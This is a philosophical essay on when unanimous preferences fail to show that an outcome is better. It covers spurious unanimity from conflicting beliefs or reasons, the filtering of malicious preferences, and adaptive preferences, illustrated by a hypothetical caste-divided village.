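Everyone prefers building the monument, so by the weak Pareto principle it is better to build it. Mongin's principle of compatible welfare supports the opposite conclusion, because each survivor's life will go worse. Mongin's smokers also preferred what was bad for them, but one could blame that on weakness of will, whereas the survivors are neither weak-willed nor misinformed.

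A preferentist could deny that the verdicts conflict by saying that the survivors must be better off with the monument, since they prefer it. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, calls an account of well-being "inclusive" if it treats every preference this way, whatever its motive. He objects that such an account makes self-sacrifice impossible. If a person tried to choose what was worse for her, her preference for it would make it better for her. Sobel asks whether you would rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest or get an important boost to your career. Someone could surely choose the forest without thinking it was the better option for her.

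Inclusive accounts also put people at a disadvantage for being fair. Sobel takes an example from Gibbard in which Desdemona and Iago are sharing a cake. Iago wants all of it. Desdemona wants an even split, but only because that would be fair. If getting the division one prefers makes one better off, the natural compromise is halfway between the two preferences, which leaves Desdemona with a quarter. If she accepts this theory of fairness, she will now prefer a quarter, so the halfway point moves to an eighth, then a sixteenth, and so on towards nothing.

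Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, traces the difficulty to an ambiguity in the word "preference". In an example he takes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Jill drinks water with dinner because she promised her husband to stay sober. We could say that she prefers wine but is keeping her promise, or that she prefers water, all things considered. Fanciullo would call her liking for wine a genuine preference, because it reflects what attracts her, and her preference for water a behavioural one, because it reflects everything that disposes her to act, including her promise. In his view, genuine preferences are closely connected with welfare, and behavioural ones with choice.

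In these terms, the survivors have a behavioural preference for the monument and a genuine preference for keeping their money. If the project thrilled them, it might make their lives better despite the hunger. An observer who knew only that everyone was in favour could not tell whether the project thrilled them or they would genuinely prefer to keep their money.

The survivors may still be right to build. Anyone who says the monument makes things worse because it leaves everyone worse off is assuming that only the survivors' welfare counts, but the survivors think the dead count too. Their agreement is a good reason to let them go ahead, but it does not show that they will be better off.

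### When people wish each other harm

Well-informed people will not unanimously prefer something that is worse for all of them merely because they care about one another's welfare. Suppose Ana and Ben each rank states by adding their own welfare to twice the other's. If their welfare falls from 10 each to 4 each, both scores fall from 30 to 12, so both oppose the change. People who care about one another can agree on a loss for everyone only if they also care about something else, such as the dead, or are mistaken. For example, Ana and Ben might both go to a festival that neither enjoys because each wrongly thinks the other loves it.

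Malice can lead people to unanimously prefer a state that is worse for each of them, even if they make no mistakes. Suppose that Ana and Ben each rank states by their own welfare minus twice the other's. Both then score welfare levels of (10, 10) at −10 and (4, 4) at −4, so both would welcome a fire that burned down their barns and lowered each one's welfare from 10 to 4.

Something similar could explain part of the village's unanimity. If two clans of latrine-clearers hate each other, each may prefer staying at the bottom to seeing the other buy land. Both would then oppose the open order even though it would make them both better off.

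Sen's best-known example of a malicious preference involves only one malicious person. As Chang describes it, the government can benefit a poorer person at a richer person's expense in two ways. It can tax the richer person and give the money to the poorer one, or it can let the poorer person torture the richer one, which the poorer person enjoys. Suppose that either policy raises the poorer person's utility from 4 to 10 and lowers the richer person's from 12 to 9. A welfarist must then say that the two resulting states are equally good, since each person's utility is the same in both. Sen found it hard to accept that a person's joy from torturing should have the same weight as his enjoyment of food or shelter.

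The example directly contradicts Pareto indifference. It also threatens the weak Pareto principle, by Kaplow and Shavell's continuity argument, since both people would prefer the torture state if each also got an extra pinch of salt.

The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare replied that examples like this are too fantastic to test a moral theory. He thought that people's ordinary principles are for ordinary life, and that no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews so intensely that his satisfaction could outweigh their suffering. Chang answers that the desires do not have to be intense if enough people have them. If each persecutor gains 1 unit and each victim loses 1,000, the gains of 1,001 persecutors outweigh the loss of one victim. Some examples are also realistic. The satisfaction of racial prejudice could make the total gains from a segregationist policy exceed the losses when its other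 gains and losses are nearly equal.

### Which preferences to leave out

The economist John Harsanyi was a utilitarian, but in a 1977 essay he excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the calculation of social utility. He reasoned that utilitarianism is based on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help him hurt another. According to Chang, Harsanyi also set aside people's moral preferences but kept their concern for family and friends.

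If we launder Ana's and Ben's preferences by removing their malice, each cares only about his or her own welfare, and both prefer (10, 10) to (4, 4), which reverses their original unanimous preference. In Sen's example, laundering removes the torturer's pleasure, so his utility is lower in the torture state than in the tax state. A theory that ranks states by laundered utilities can therefore favour the tax.

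The political theorist Robert Goodin, who called such exclusions "input filters", thought they could be consistent with respecting people's preferences in a broad sense. He also observed that people launder their own preferences in collective decisions by expressing only a few of them as political demands. A man who wants his neighbour ruined rarely gives this as his reason for opposing the neighbour's new mill. But people censor only the preferences they are ashamed of, so nobody will hide contempt for latrine-clearers if the village considers it respectable.

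Ronald Dworkin, the American legal philosopher, proposed a wider filter. He distinguished personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. A white applicant to a segregated law school might favour segregation because it improves his chances of admission, or because he despises black people. Dworkin thought utilitarians should ignore external preferences, since including them would be a form of double counting. A black applicant would lose out not only to the demands of those competing for places but also to the contempt of people who had nothing at stake.

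The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring people's external preferences would be undercounting. Chang agrees that Dworkin's charge begs the question, because counting these preferences looks like double counting only if one already assumes that they should not count.

Dworkin had a better argument. A Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied, just because they are Jews, denies the premise that everyone's preferences count equally. Utilitarianism is based on this premise, so a utilitarian cannot treat the Nazi's preference as just another taste. Chang sees no strict contradiction in counting it, since someone can believe a theory is false and still give weight to the satisfaction of people who believe it. But a utilitarian who counted it would make her policies depend on how popular the false theory was, and would sacrifice some people's interests to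 other people's errors. Dworkin's argument would also exclude any preference that came from a non-utilitarian theory of justice, however egalitarian.

Dworkin's filter would exclude most of the preferences the villagers share, because a preference for the hierarchy is largely a preference about what other people may own and whom they may marry.

### A self the person may not endorse

Excluding a person's malicious preferences protects her neighbours, but excluding those based on duty or altruism leaves out some of what she cares about most. An official who considers only the survivors' interest in their own incomes will refuse, for their sake, to build the monument. Sobel compares this to a waiter whose customer orders a salad. The waiter asks what she would want if health did not matter, and when she says ice cream, he brings it and claims that he is not imposing his own views on her.

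It is also hard to say which preferences concern a person's own good. Removing only her moral preferences is not enough, because people also sacrifice themselves for a team, a department or a country. Sobel points out that if he came to want the best for everyone called David, this would be neither a moral preference nor one closely connected with his well-being. The philosopher Mark Overvold suggested counting only preferences for things that could not happen unless the person existed. This test excludes a desire that the rain forest be preserved, but it includes a person's desire to keep her own promises, which few people would call self-interested.

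Sobel proposes that people should decide for themselves which of their informed concerns will count, knowing how the procedure will combine them with everyone else's. He calls this the autonomy principle. If Desdemona knew someone would split the difference, she could ask for the whole cake. That would be honest, because she does want the cake for herself and would be leaving fairness to the procedure. The survivors could give all their weight to the monument.

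Sobel admits that people might answer strategically, and he does not claim that whatever they choose to put forward is part of their well-being. So the autonomy principle can justify building the monument, but it cannot show that the survivors would be better off. It also does not exclude malice, because Ana could choose to put forward her wish to ruin Ben. Excluding malice requires a reason like Harsanyi's, which does not depend on Ana's approval.

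### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Mongin's main argument against the Pareto principle does not depend on anyone being malicious, self-sacrificing or irrational. He assumes that everyone is rational and can give reasons for their preferences, and then asks what happens if those reasons conflict. His argument concerns an observer who wants to rank two options on the basis of people's views:

1. The observer needs a reason to rank one option above the other.
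2. The fact that people prefer an option is not by itself such a reason.
3. The observer may consider only people's preferences and their reasons for them, without adding any values of her own.

The observer therefore has to rely on people's reasons. If those reasons conflict, she cannot follow all of them, and she lacks the principle she would need to choose between them. Mongin concludes only that unanimity fails to settle the question, not that she should favour the option everyone rejects.

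Mongin illustrates this with a poor country, L, whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour, T. An international organisation will pay for it. Some people in L expect the bridge to bring in so many products and people from T that it ends a way of life they consider backward. The rest love that way of life and think L is too small to interest T's businesses, so they expect the bridge to bring a little convenience and change nothing else. He thinks the organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to build. One group is wrong about what will happen, so either the first group won't get the change it hoped for or the second will lose the way of life it loves.

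The same thing can happen when people choose a constitution. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a society considering a rule that requires a two-thirds majority to pass a proposal. Supporters and opponents of the proposal each believe that more than two-thirds of voters agree with them. Everyone favours the rule because each side expects to win under it.

Mongin thinks unanimity can be spurious even if everyone knows what will happen. Suppose the bridge is certain to end L's traditional way of life and to make the poor better off. The "cynics" welcome the first effect but regret the second, because the poor will then demand more say in politics. The "sentimentalists" have the opposite view. The numbers below show how much each group might value the two effects.

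| | Traditional life ends | Life gets easier for the poor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cynics | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Sentimentalists | −2 | +5 | +3 |

Both groups want the bridge. But an observer could agree with the sentimentalists about the first effect and with the cynics about the second. Her total would then be −4, so she would oppose the bridge.

Differing reasons do not by themselves make an agreement suspicious. If Ana swaps a banana for Ben's apple, she does it because she prefers apples, and he does it because he prefers bananas. Nobody would call the swap suspicious, because Ben does not mind Ana having the apple. But the cynics and sentimentalists each see as a cost what the others see as a benefit, and both groups will have to live with both effects. Mongin's objection is therefore strongest for arrangements that people share, such as the village's hierarchy. The landowners might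 like it because it keeps wages down and put up with paying for the festivals, while the latrine-clearers might love the festivals and put up with the wages.

Political compromises are often like this, and agreement is usually a good reason to carry them out. Mongin can accept that, because he separates the legitimacy of a decision from the merits of what people choose. He denies only that the agreement shows that the bridge is good.

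### The duel

Conflicting beliefs give the clearest examples of spurious unanimity. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn, although either may back out. For each man, winning is worth 1, losing (and dying) is worth −5, and not fighting is worth 0. Suppose each gives himself an 85% chance of winning. Each then expects 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10 from the duel, which is better than 0, so both prefer to fight.

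Their beliefs cannot both be right. The table shows what the duel is worth to each man if they use the same probability.

| First man's chance of winning | Value to the first man | Value to the second man |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.10 | −4.10 |
| 50% | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| 15% | −4.10 | 0.10 |

The two values always add up to −4, so no single probability makes the duel worthwhile for both men. Each should want to fight only if his chance of winning is more than five in six, and their chances cannot both be that high. An onlooker can see this without knowing who is the better shot.

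Gilboa and colleagues argue that society should not use the men's agreement to justify the duel, but they do not argue that the duel should not take place. The agreement among Broome's farmers also rests on conflicting beliefs. They all oppose flood works because each expects the river to spare her own side.

The duel also shows why conflicting beliefs cause more trouble than conflicting values. If an observer averages the values of the cynics and sentimentalists, she gets +3 for the bridge. Averaging people's values never reverses a unanimous preference when the outcomes are certain, because the average of several positive totals is positive. If she averages both the beliefs and the values of the duellists, however, she gives each man a 50% chance of winning and values either man's victory at (1 − 5)/2 = −2. The duel is therefore worth −2, although both men prefer it to not fighting. The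 decision theorist Howard Raiffa noticed in 1968 that panels of experts can produce the same kind of reversal.

Economists have proved that the problem is general. Suppose an observer has her own probabilities and values, maximises expected utility and respects every unanimous strict preference, as the Pareto principle requires. Mongin and others showed that if people's beliefs and values differ enough, she must adopt either the beliefs or the values of a single person. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that under much more general theories of rational preference, it is still difficult to satisfy the Pareto principle without ignoring some people.

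### Telling bets from shared risks

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid the impossibility by applying Pareto indifference only to options whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone agrees on. They prove that society's values must then be a weighted sum of people's values, and its probabilities a weighted sum of people's probabilities. Because the duellists disagree about the probabilities, the restricted condition does not cover the duel, and society need not endorse it.

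This restriction excludes some agreements that seem perfectly good. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) gives the example of Agnes, a computer scientist with an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success, but she does not want to risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts the chance at only 30%, but he offers to provide the $1 million in return for half the profit. By his own estimate, his expected gain is 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $800,000. They disagree about the odds, but their deal does not depend on the disagreement, because it would suit both of them at any shared probability above one in six.

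In another example, Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on whether oil will be above $100 a barrel in a year, and the winner takes both dollars. Ann bets that it will, because she thinks the chance is two-thirds. Bill thinks the chance is one-third, so he bets that it won't. Each expects to end up with about $1.33. But if they agreed on the probability, their expected amounts would add up to $2, so at most one of them could expect to gain.

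To separate these cases, the 2014 paper defines a stricter form of Pareto dominance. One option no-betting-Pareto dominates another if it meets two conditions:

- Everyone whom the choice affects prefers it, given their own beliefs.
- There is a single belief such that, if they all held it, they would all still prefer it.

The start-up meets both conditions, but the duel and the oil bet fail the second. To test the second condition, an observer needs to know what people value but not what they believe.

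Beliefs and tastes are treated differently because tastes cannot be wrong. If Ana likes apples and Ben likes bananas, neither is mistaken, but Ann or Bill will turn out to have been wrong when the price of oil becomes known. This distinction is convincing for fruit. Harsanyi and Dworkin would add that the second condition does not exclude malice, since Ana and Ben both want the fire that would burn down their barns and agree about what it would do.

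The second condition also excludes fewer agreements than Mongin would. Suppose that an influx from T is worth +10 to the people of L who want to modernise and −10 to those who love the old ways, while extra convenience without an influx is worth +1 to everyone. If the chance of an influx were 5%, the bridge would be worth 1.45 to the modernisers and 0.45 to the traditionalists. Both groups could favour it at that probability, so it passes the test. For Mongin, the problem is the conflict between people's actual reasons, which a belief that some of them do not hold cannot remove.

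Gilboa and colleagues intend their test to be cautious, so it overrides the ordinary Pareto principle only when no shared belief could support the agreement. They do not require the shared belief to lie between people's actual beliefs, because everyone might be mistaken. Other economists have been stricter. Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong consider only beliefs that are mixtures of people's own. Gabrielle Gayer has suggested that each person should have to gain according to everybody's beliefs.

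### Sharing a belief may not be enough

Mongin has an example in which even full agreement about probabilities is misleading. Suppose that one ball in ten in an urn is white. Ana and Ben each draw a ball in secret and put it back. They then say whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. (Zero counts as even.)

1. If Ana has drawn a white ball, she thinks the total is even only if Ben has drawn one too. She gives this a 10% chance, so she says "odd". If she has not drawn a white ball, she says "even".
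2. Ben reasons in the same way.
3. Suppose that both say "odd". An observer can work out that both drew a white ball, so the total is two, which is even.

Ana and Ben agree that the total is 90% likely to be odd, but the observer should be certain that it is even. If Ana and Ben had heard each other's answers, they would have changed their minds.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a similar objection, that the 2004 repair can require society to share a unanimous preference that everyone would drop if they adequately pooled their private information. The paper adds that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the repair would also know enough to pool the information for them.

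This could easily happen in the village. Each latrine-clearer might have seen the council cheat her family out of grain once and assumed it was an isolated case. They would all agree that the council is mostly honest, but if they told each other what they had seen, they would discover that it had cheated all their families.

Recent work also considers people who do not assign exact probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes two politicians who accept the same set of probabilities and still reach a spuriously unanimous verdict, so shared uncertainty does not guarantee shared reasons. The paper proposes a weaker Pareto principle that applies when people have the same tastes, and shows that under this principle society must take account of every combination of people's individual probabilities. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*,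 argue that the no-betting test may be too narrow for people without exact probabilities, because it requires a single probability that would justify the trade for everyone.

### Before and after the coin falls

Economists call the Pareto principle *ex ante* when it applies to risky options, before anyone knows what will happen, and *ex post* when it applies only to final outcomes. An *ex post* approach easily avoids endorsing the duel. One man dies in every outcome, so there is no outcome that both men prefer to not fighting.

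Some critics reject the *ex ante* principle even when people have the same correct beliefs. Suppose Ana and Ben are both ill, and a doctor has to give them the same medicine. One medicine will bring both to a welfare level of 5. A second, risky medicine will bring one of them to 11 and leave the other at 0, and each has an equal chance of being the one who benefits. The risky medicine gives each an expected level of 5.5, and both prefer it.

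Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argued in *Decide As You Would With Full Information!* (2013) that a decision-maker who cares about inequality should sometimes overrule such a preference. Suppose the doctor thinks (5, 5) is better than either (11, 0) or (0, 11). The priority view, with its square roots, supports this ranking, because (5, 5) scores about 4.5 and the unequal outcomes about 3.3. She knows she would choose the safe medicine if she found out who would recover, whichever patient it was, so she should choose it now. Otherwise she would be using her ignorance to justify an outcome she would reject if she knew who would be left ill.

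This is a strong argument for anyone who would choose (5, 5) if they knew the result. But it may not satisfy Ana and Ben, who want to take a risk with their own health and are not mistaken about the odds.

*Welfare and autonomy under risk* (Cibinel 2024) defends following people's unanimous preferences on grounds of autonomy, but only under strict conditions. Everyone, including the decision-maker, must have the same evidence and assign the same probabilities. People's preferences must be rational and based on their own welfare. Cibinel does not assume that people are selfish, only that their self-interested preferences are the right ones to count. Under these conditions, the usual excuses for overruling people do not apply. The remaining disagreement is about how much risk to take, which may have several reasonable answers.

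Cibinel then shows that respecting people's attitudes to risk conflicts with welfarism. Suppose one policy leads to (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability, and another leads to (5, 5) for certain.

1. If both people like risk, they prefer the gamble, so by the *ex ante* Pareto principle it is better.
2. The gamble can be better only if at least one of its outcomes is better than (5, 5). By impartiality, its two outcomes are equally good, so both are better than (5, 5).
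3. If both people dislike risk, they prefer the safe policy, and the same reasoning implies that (5, 5) is better than either unequal outcome.

The welfare levels are the same in both cases, but the ranking of the outcomes differs, so something besides welfare must affect how good an outcome is. Kaplow and Shavell's theorem concerns a single society with fixed preferences. Cibinel compares two possible societies whose members differ in their attitudes to risk, so his result does not contradict the theorem.

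Some difficulties remain even if we give up welfarism. Cibinel proves that any theory that respects people's autonomy in this way has at least one of two drawbacks. Either it fails to give welfare its proper importance, or it gives some people's welfare priority over others' because of their attitudes to risk, even in choices that involve no risk. It seems odd that being cautious should strengthen or weaken a person's claim to a medicine that is certain to work.

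Someone who wants to avoid both drawbacks can reject the *ex ante* principle and still say that Ana and Ben should get what they want, as Broome says of his farmers. But she would want Ana and Ben to have actually agreed to the gamble, not merely to prefer it.

The villagers do not meet Cibinel's conditions. They have spent their lives under the hierarchy, so an open order would be a risk for all of them, and they have different evidence about such an order. A landowner who trades in the neighbouring towns has seen people of low birth run shops there, while a latrine-clearer who has never left the village may know only what the landowner tells her.

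## Preferences shaped by the conditions they approve

Better information would help a latrine-clearer who knows the outside world only through her landowner, but it might not be enough if the hierarchy has shaped her wants as well as her beliefs. Her preference for the hierarchy would then be one of its effects, and citing that preference to defend the hierarchy would be using the effect to justify the cause.

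### The fox and the grapes

In a fable retold by La Fontaine, a starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis, can't reach them, and declares them too green to eat. In *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Elster (1983) used the fable to pose a problem for utilitarians. If only the satisfaction of wants matters, nobody loses anything when the fox goes without grapes, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them. Elster concludes in the title chapter that a preference with this origin can hardly justify keeping the grapes from him.

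The same thing could happen in the village.

1. At fifteen, a girl from the lowest rank badly wants a field of her own. The council's rule puts one out of reach, and the wish makes her unhappy.
2. Over the years, land comes to seem less attractive to her. She has not decided to stop wanting it or learned anything new about farming, and she does not notice the change.
3. At thirty she would rather clear latrines than own a field, and she is more satisfied than she was at fifteen. The rule, the work and the pay are the same as before.

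Elster calls preferences with such a history adaptive. Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition, points out that the fable does not quite fit the idea. The fox mistakenly believes that the ripe grapes are sour, and one bite would correct him. If he had simply stopped wanting grapes, there would be no mistake to correct.

A person can also change her desires on purpose, as Stoics and Buddhists do when they try to want only what the world will give them. Elster calls this character planning. The fox's desires are instead changed by a drive that works "behind his back". Elster was enthusiastic about character planning in an earlier book, but he came to think it had limits, because people cannot produce some states of mind by aiming at them. An insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep stays awake, and a girl who resolves to stop wanting a field may keep thinking about it.

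Learning can also change preferences. Suppose the girl spends a season on a cousin's farm in another village and hates it. She now dislikes farming because of what it is like, so her dislike should survive if the council repeals its rule. If her dislike is adaptive, it should fade once she can have a field. Elster used this difference in reversibility to distinguish learned preferences from adaptive ones, though nobody can apply the test while the rule is in force.

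Holton distinguishes two objections that Elster makes to the theory that we should satisfy people's desires. One is that the fox would have done better with the grapes, however well he copes without them. The other is that the theory gives no guidance if desires adapt completely, because people will be satisfied whatever we do. Suppose that everyone prefers the order they grow up in, whether it is the hierarchy or the open order. By the weak Pareto principle, the hierarchy is then better given the preferences people have under it, and the open order is better given the preferences they would have there. Kaplow and Shavell could avoid this difficulty because they held preferences fixed, but a village choosing its future cannot avoid it.

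### The widows of Singur

Sen's best-known evidence of adaptation comes from a survey of Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Lal and Seal published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949). According to Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in "indifferent" health, but only 2.5% of widows did. For indifferent health alone, the figures were 45.6% of widowers and no widows.

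Sen (1992), in *Objectivity and Position*, reports that Indian females died at higher rates than males from a few months after birth until the age of 35 or 40, yet women reported no more illness than men, and sometimes much less. When interviewers asked rural women about inequality between the sexes, few saw any, and some commentators took this as proof that there was none. Sen thinks women answered this way because they had less education and had come to accept discomfort as part of life, and that their sense of harmony helped sustain the inequality.

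The survey shows that the two groups answered very differently, but it doesn't show why. The percentages are reported without medical findings that could be used to check them. Widowers could remarry more easily than widows, so the men who stayed single may have been older or sicker. A widow who says she is well may be healthy, may be ill without recognising it, or may know she is ill and see no point in telling a stranger. She may also know she is ill and no longer mind, which is the only one of these cases that resembles a fox who has stopped wanting grapes.

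Sen drew similar conclusions about whole regions. Kerala had a life expectancy of more than 70, compared with an Indian average of 57, but its people reported more illness than people in any other Indian state. Bihar and Uttar Pradesh had very high mortality and little reported illness. Americans reported even more illness than Keralans. Sen's explanation is that education and regular visits to doctors make people healthier and also more aware of what is wrong with them.

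However, when Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017) compared individuals in a 2014 national survey for *Morbidity in India since 1944*, they found that people of lower social and economic status reported more illness. They also cite a 2009 study by S. V. Subramanian and colleagues, in which Indians with no education were 2.5 times as likely as those with post-secondary education to report being sick in the previous 15 days. But in a study of Kerala that they cite, the highest-spending group was 41% more likely to report illness than the lowest-spending group.

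These results count against any claim that poor people are generally unaware of being ill, but they do not show that poor people report all their illnesses. Suppose that 60 of every 100 uneducated people are ill and half of those 60 say so, while 20 of every 100 educated people are ill and all 20 say so. The uneducated would then report more illness, 30 cases to 20, even though half of theirs goes unreported.

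Studies of life satisfaction also suggest that adaptation is incomplete. Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener, in *Making the Best of a Bad Situation* (2001), interviewed 83 slum residents, sex workers and homeless people in Calcutta. The interviewees rated their lives as a whole at 1.93 on average, on a scale from 1 to 3 where 2 was neutral. That is low, but perhaps not as low as an outsider would expect. Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi, in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (2016), followed almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Life satisfaction fell when people became poor and showed little sign of recovering while they remained poor.

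A woman born into the lowest rank may adapt more fully than Germans who become poor, because unlike them she has no memory of anything better. Still, the evidence gives no reason to expect all deprived people to be content. A visitor who heard no complaints from the lowest rank of a real village should wonder whether its members were speaking freely before concluding that they had adapted.

### Choosing to stay in the machine

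People may also prefer an arrangement simply because it is the one they have. The best-known evidence concerns a thought experiment in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* about a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank. Nozick expected his readers to refuse to plug in for life, and many philosophers inferred that people care about living in the real world and not only about how their lives feel.

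Felipe De Brigard suspected that people might refuse because plugging in meant giving up the life they had. So in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), he asked 72 American university students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, and to say whether they would leave it. He gave three groups different accounts of their real lives.

| Life outside the machine | Would leave |
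|---|---|
| No details | 54% |
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If the students had cared above all about reality, most of them should have left in every case, and nearly all should have left for Monaco if they had cared only about the quality of their experiences. De Brigard attributed their choices to status quo bias, a tendency to favour what one already has.

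Later experiments support part of this. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers found that 84% of participants refused to enter the machine in Nozick's original version. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven put the figure at 71% in 2018. So most people refuse to enter the machine, but only about half would leave it. Weijers also described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and half outside it, so that neither was the status quo. A small majority of participants said the machine would be best for him.

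The experiments used small samples and imaginary choices, and reversing the choice changed more than the status quo. A student who left the machine would be leaving the only friends and family she remembered, and caring about them is not obviously a bias. The latrine-clearer likewise has attachments in the village that she would not have formed elsewhere. But the experiments make it plausible that she prefers the hierarchy partly because it is what exists, and that she would have felt the same about the open order if she had grown up in it.

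### Three tests for a suspect preference

Elster's test lets a critic judge a preference by how it formed, without deciding what is good for people. But it disqualifies too many preferences. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum observes that many of us wanted to fly like birds as children and are better off for having given up the wish. The test also seems to miss people who never wanted more, such as a latrine-clearer who has never imagined having a field and so has not come to value one less.

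Nussbaum's own test compares what people accept with a list of central capabilities, things she thinks every society should enable its members to do and be. The list includes bodily health, practical reason, and control over one's surroundings, which covers political participation and the right to hold property. She describes Jayamma, a woman who had carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. The men did lighter work for higher pay, and only they could be promoted. Jayamma did not protest, because she took this to be how things were. Nussbaum thinks such acquiescence gives no reason to leave the arrangement alone.

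Nussbaum cares whether people have a capability, not whether they use it, so a hermit who could own land but chooses not to is no cause for concern. Her test handles lifelong deprivation well, but it relies on her list of capabilities. A villager who rejects the list will feel that Nussbaum has overruled her, even if the list came out of discussions with women in many countries.

Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), tries to give the person herself more say. In her account, a preference is inappropriately adaptive if it meets three conditions:

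- It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
- She formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing.
- She might be persuaded to change it if she examined it and experienced better conditions.

The last condition makes the critic's judgement a prediction that the person can prove wrong. Khader also denies that adaptive preferences show a general lack of autonomy. A woman who accepts eating last may bargain hard at the market, so the critic should not assume she cannot think for herself.

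The table applies the tests to four villagers.

| Villager | History | Central capabilities | Khader's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latrine-clearer who once wanted a field | Suspect | Suspect | Suspect if she might change her mind |
| Latrine-clearer who never wanted one | Unclear | Suspect | Suspect if she might change her mind |
| Tenant who gave up hope of becoming a singer because he had no voice | Suspect | Not suspect | Not suspect |
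| Landowner's son who gave his land away and could buy it back | Not suspect | Not suspect | Not suspect |

The tests give different results because they assess different things. A preference's history bears on whether it is good evidence of what is valuable to the person, while the list bears on whether she lacks something that others owe her. Khader's conditions are the most useful of the three for the critic of the village, because they connect the latrine-clearer's situation with a view she might come to hold. They are also the hardest to apply, since "might be persuaded" could cover almost anyone if the right person did the persuading.

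### When adapting makes sense

People would be miserable if they never gave up on anything. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, describes a teenager, Ann, who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice. Singing lessons won't help, so Zinke thinks her parents should interest her in painting or sport. Zinke cites the philosopher Donald Bruckner, who has defended adaptive preferences and given weight to whether people endorse them on reflection.

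This is right about Ann, and it may be right about the latrine-clearer too. If nothing she does will change the council's rule, she has good reason to stop thinking about land. But that reason depends on the rule staying in place, and the council can repeal it at any time. It would be absurd for the council to say that she doesn't need a field because she has sensibly stopped hoping for one. Ann's case is different because no one has barred her from a singing career by decree.

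H. E. Baber, in *Adaptive Preference* (2007), argues that many supposed examples are not cases of adaptation. Jayamma would presumably have taken higher pay if anyone had offered it. She kept quiet because protest would have left her worse off, which was rational given her bad options. Her choice shows that she preferred an unfair job to no job, not that she preferred low pay to high pay. On this view, poverty is bad for people because it frustrates the preferences they actually have, so preferentists can condemn it without calling anyone's preferences defective. In a related criticism of Sen, the economist Bina Agarwal argued in 1997 that women who comply with unfair customs may see that the customs are unfair but lack the power to do anything about it.

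Baber's argument is a good corrective and probably explains much real acquiescence. But it cannot explain everything in the village, where the latrine-clearers strictly prefer the hierarchy to an order in which they could own land. Some of them might be making a subtler bargain, because they expect that landowners in an open order would stop helping them in bad years. The critic could test this by asking them to compare the hierarchy with an open order that guaranteed them grain. Those who then preferred the open order had been making the best of their options, but the preferences of those who still favored the hierarchy would need a different explanation.

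A more serious worry is that calling a preference adaptive lets comfortable people ignore what others say about their own lives. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger, in *The Disability Paradox* (1999), interviewed 153 disabled people and found that 54% of those with serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. An outsider could dismiss these answers as adaptive. Elizabeth Barnes, in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), objects that this reasoning is circular, because the outsider discounts their contentment on the assumption that disability makes life worse, and so sets aside the best evidence that it does not. The same reasoning would have discredited gay people who said they were glad to be gay in a society that pitied them.

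Barnes's objection is strongest against tests that rely on an outsider's view of a good life. If Nussbaum's list includes bodily health, a contented wheelchair user may fail the test before anyone asks about her life. Elster's test is fairer in principle, but outsiders rarely know how a person's preferences arose, and they tend to ask only about people whose lives they would not want. They seldom ask whether landowners value rank merely because they were born to it. A critic who doubts the latrine-clearer's contentment because of how it arose should be equally willing to doubt the landowners' contentment.

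Khader replies that suspicion about a person's preferences is a reason to talk with her, not a license to overrule her. That would satisfy many disabled critics, who object to other people deciding for them. The wheelchair user's case also differs from the latrine-clearers' in how contentment is used, regardless of whose life is better. No one relies on her contentment to defend keeping her out of a building, whereas the council relies on theirs to defend a rule that keeps them off the land, and their adjustment to that rule does little to justify it.

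### Changing people instead of the world

Preferentists face a further problem even if no one's preferences are adaptive. A preference is satisfied when it matches the facts, so we can achieve satisfaction by changing either the facts or the preference. Zinke observes that if Ben is starving, we could feed him or try to make him want to die. If only satisfaction matters, we have no reason in principle to prefer feeding him.

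Zinke imagines a preference adjustment machine that deletes every unsatisfied preference and creates strong preferences for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the machine makes people passionately want it to be even. Everyone would then be maximally satisfied, so preference utilitarians should want us all connected to the machine. They might reply that most people strongly prefer not to have their preferences tampered with, but the machine can change that preference first.

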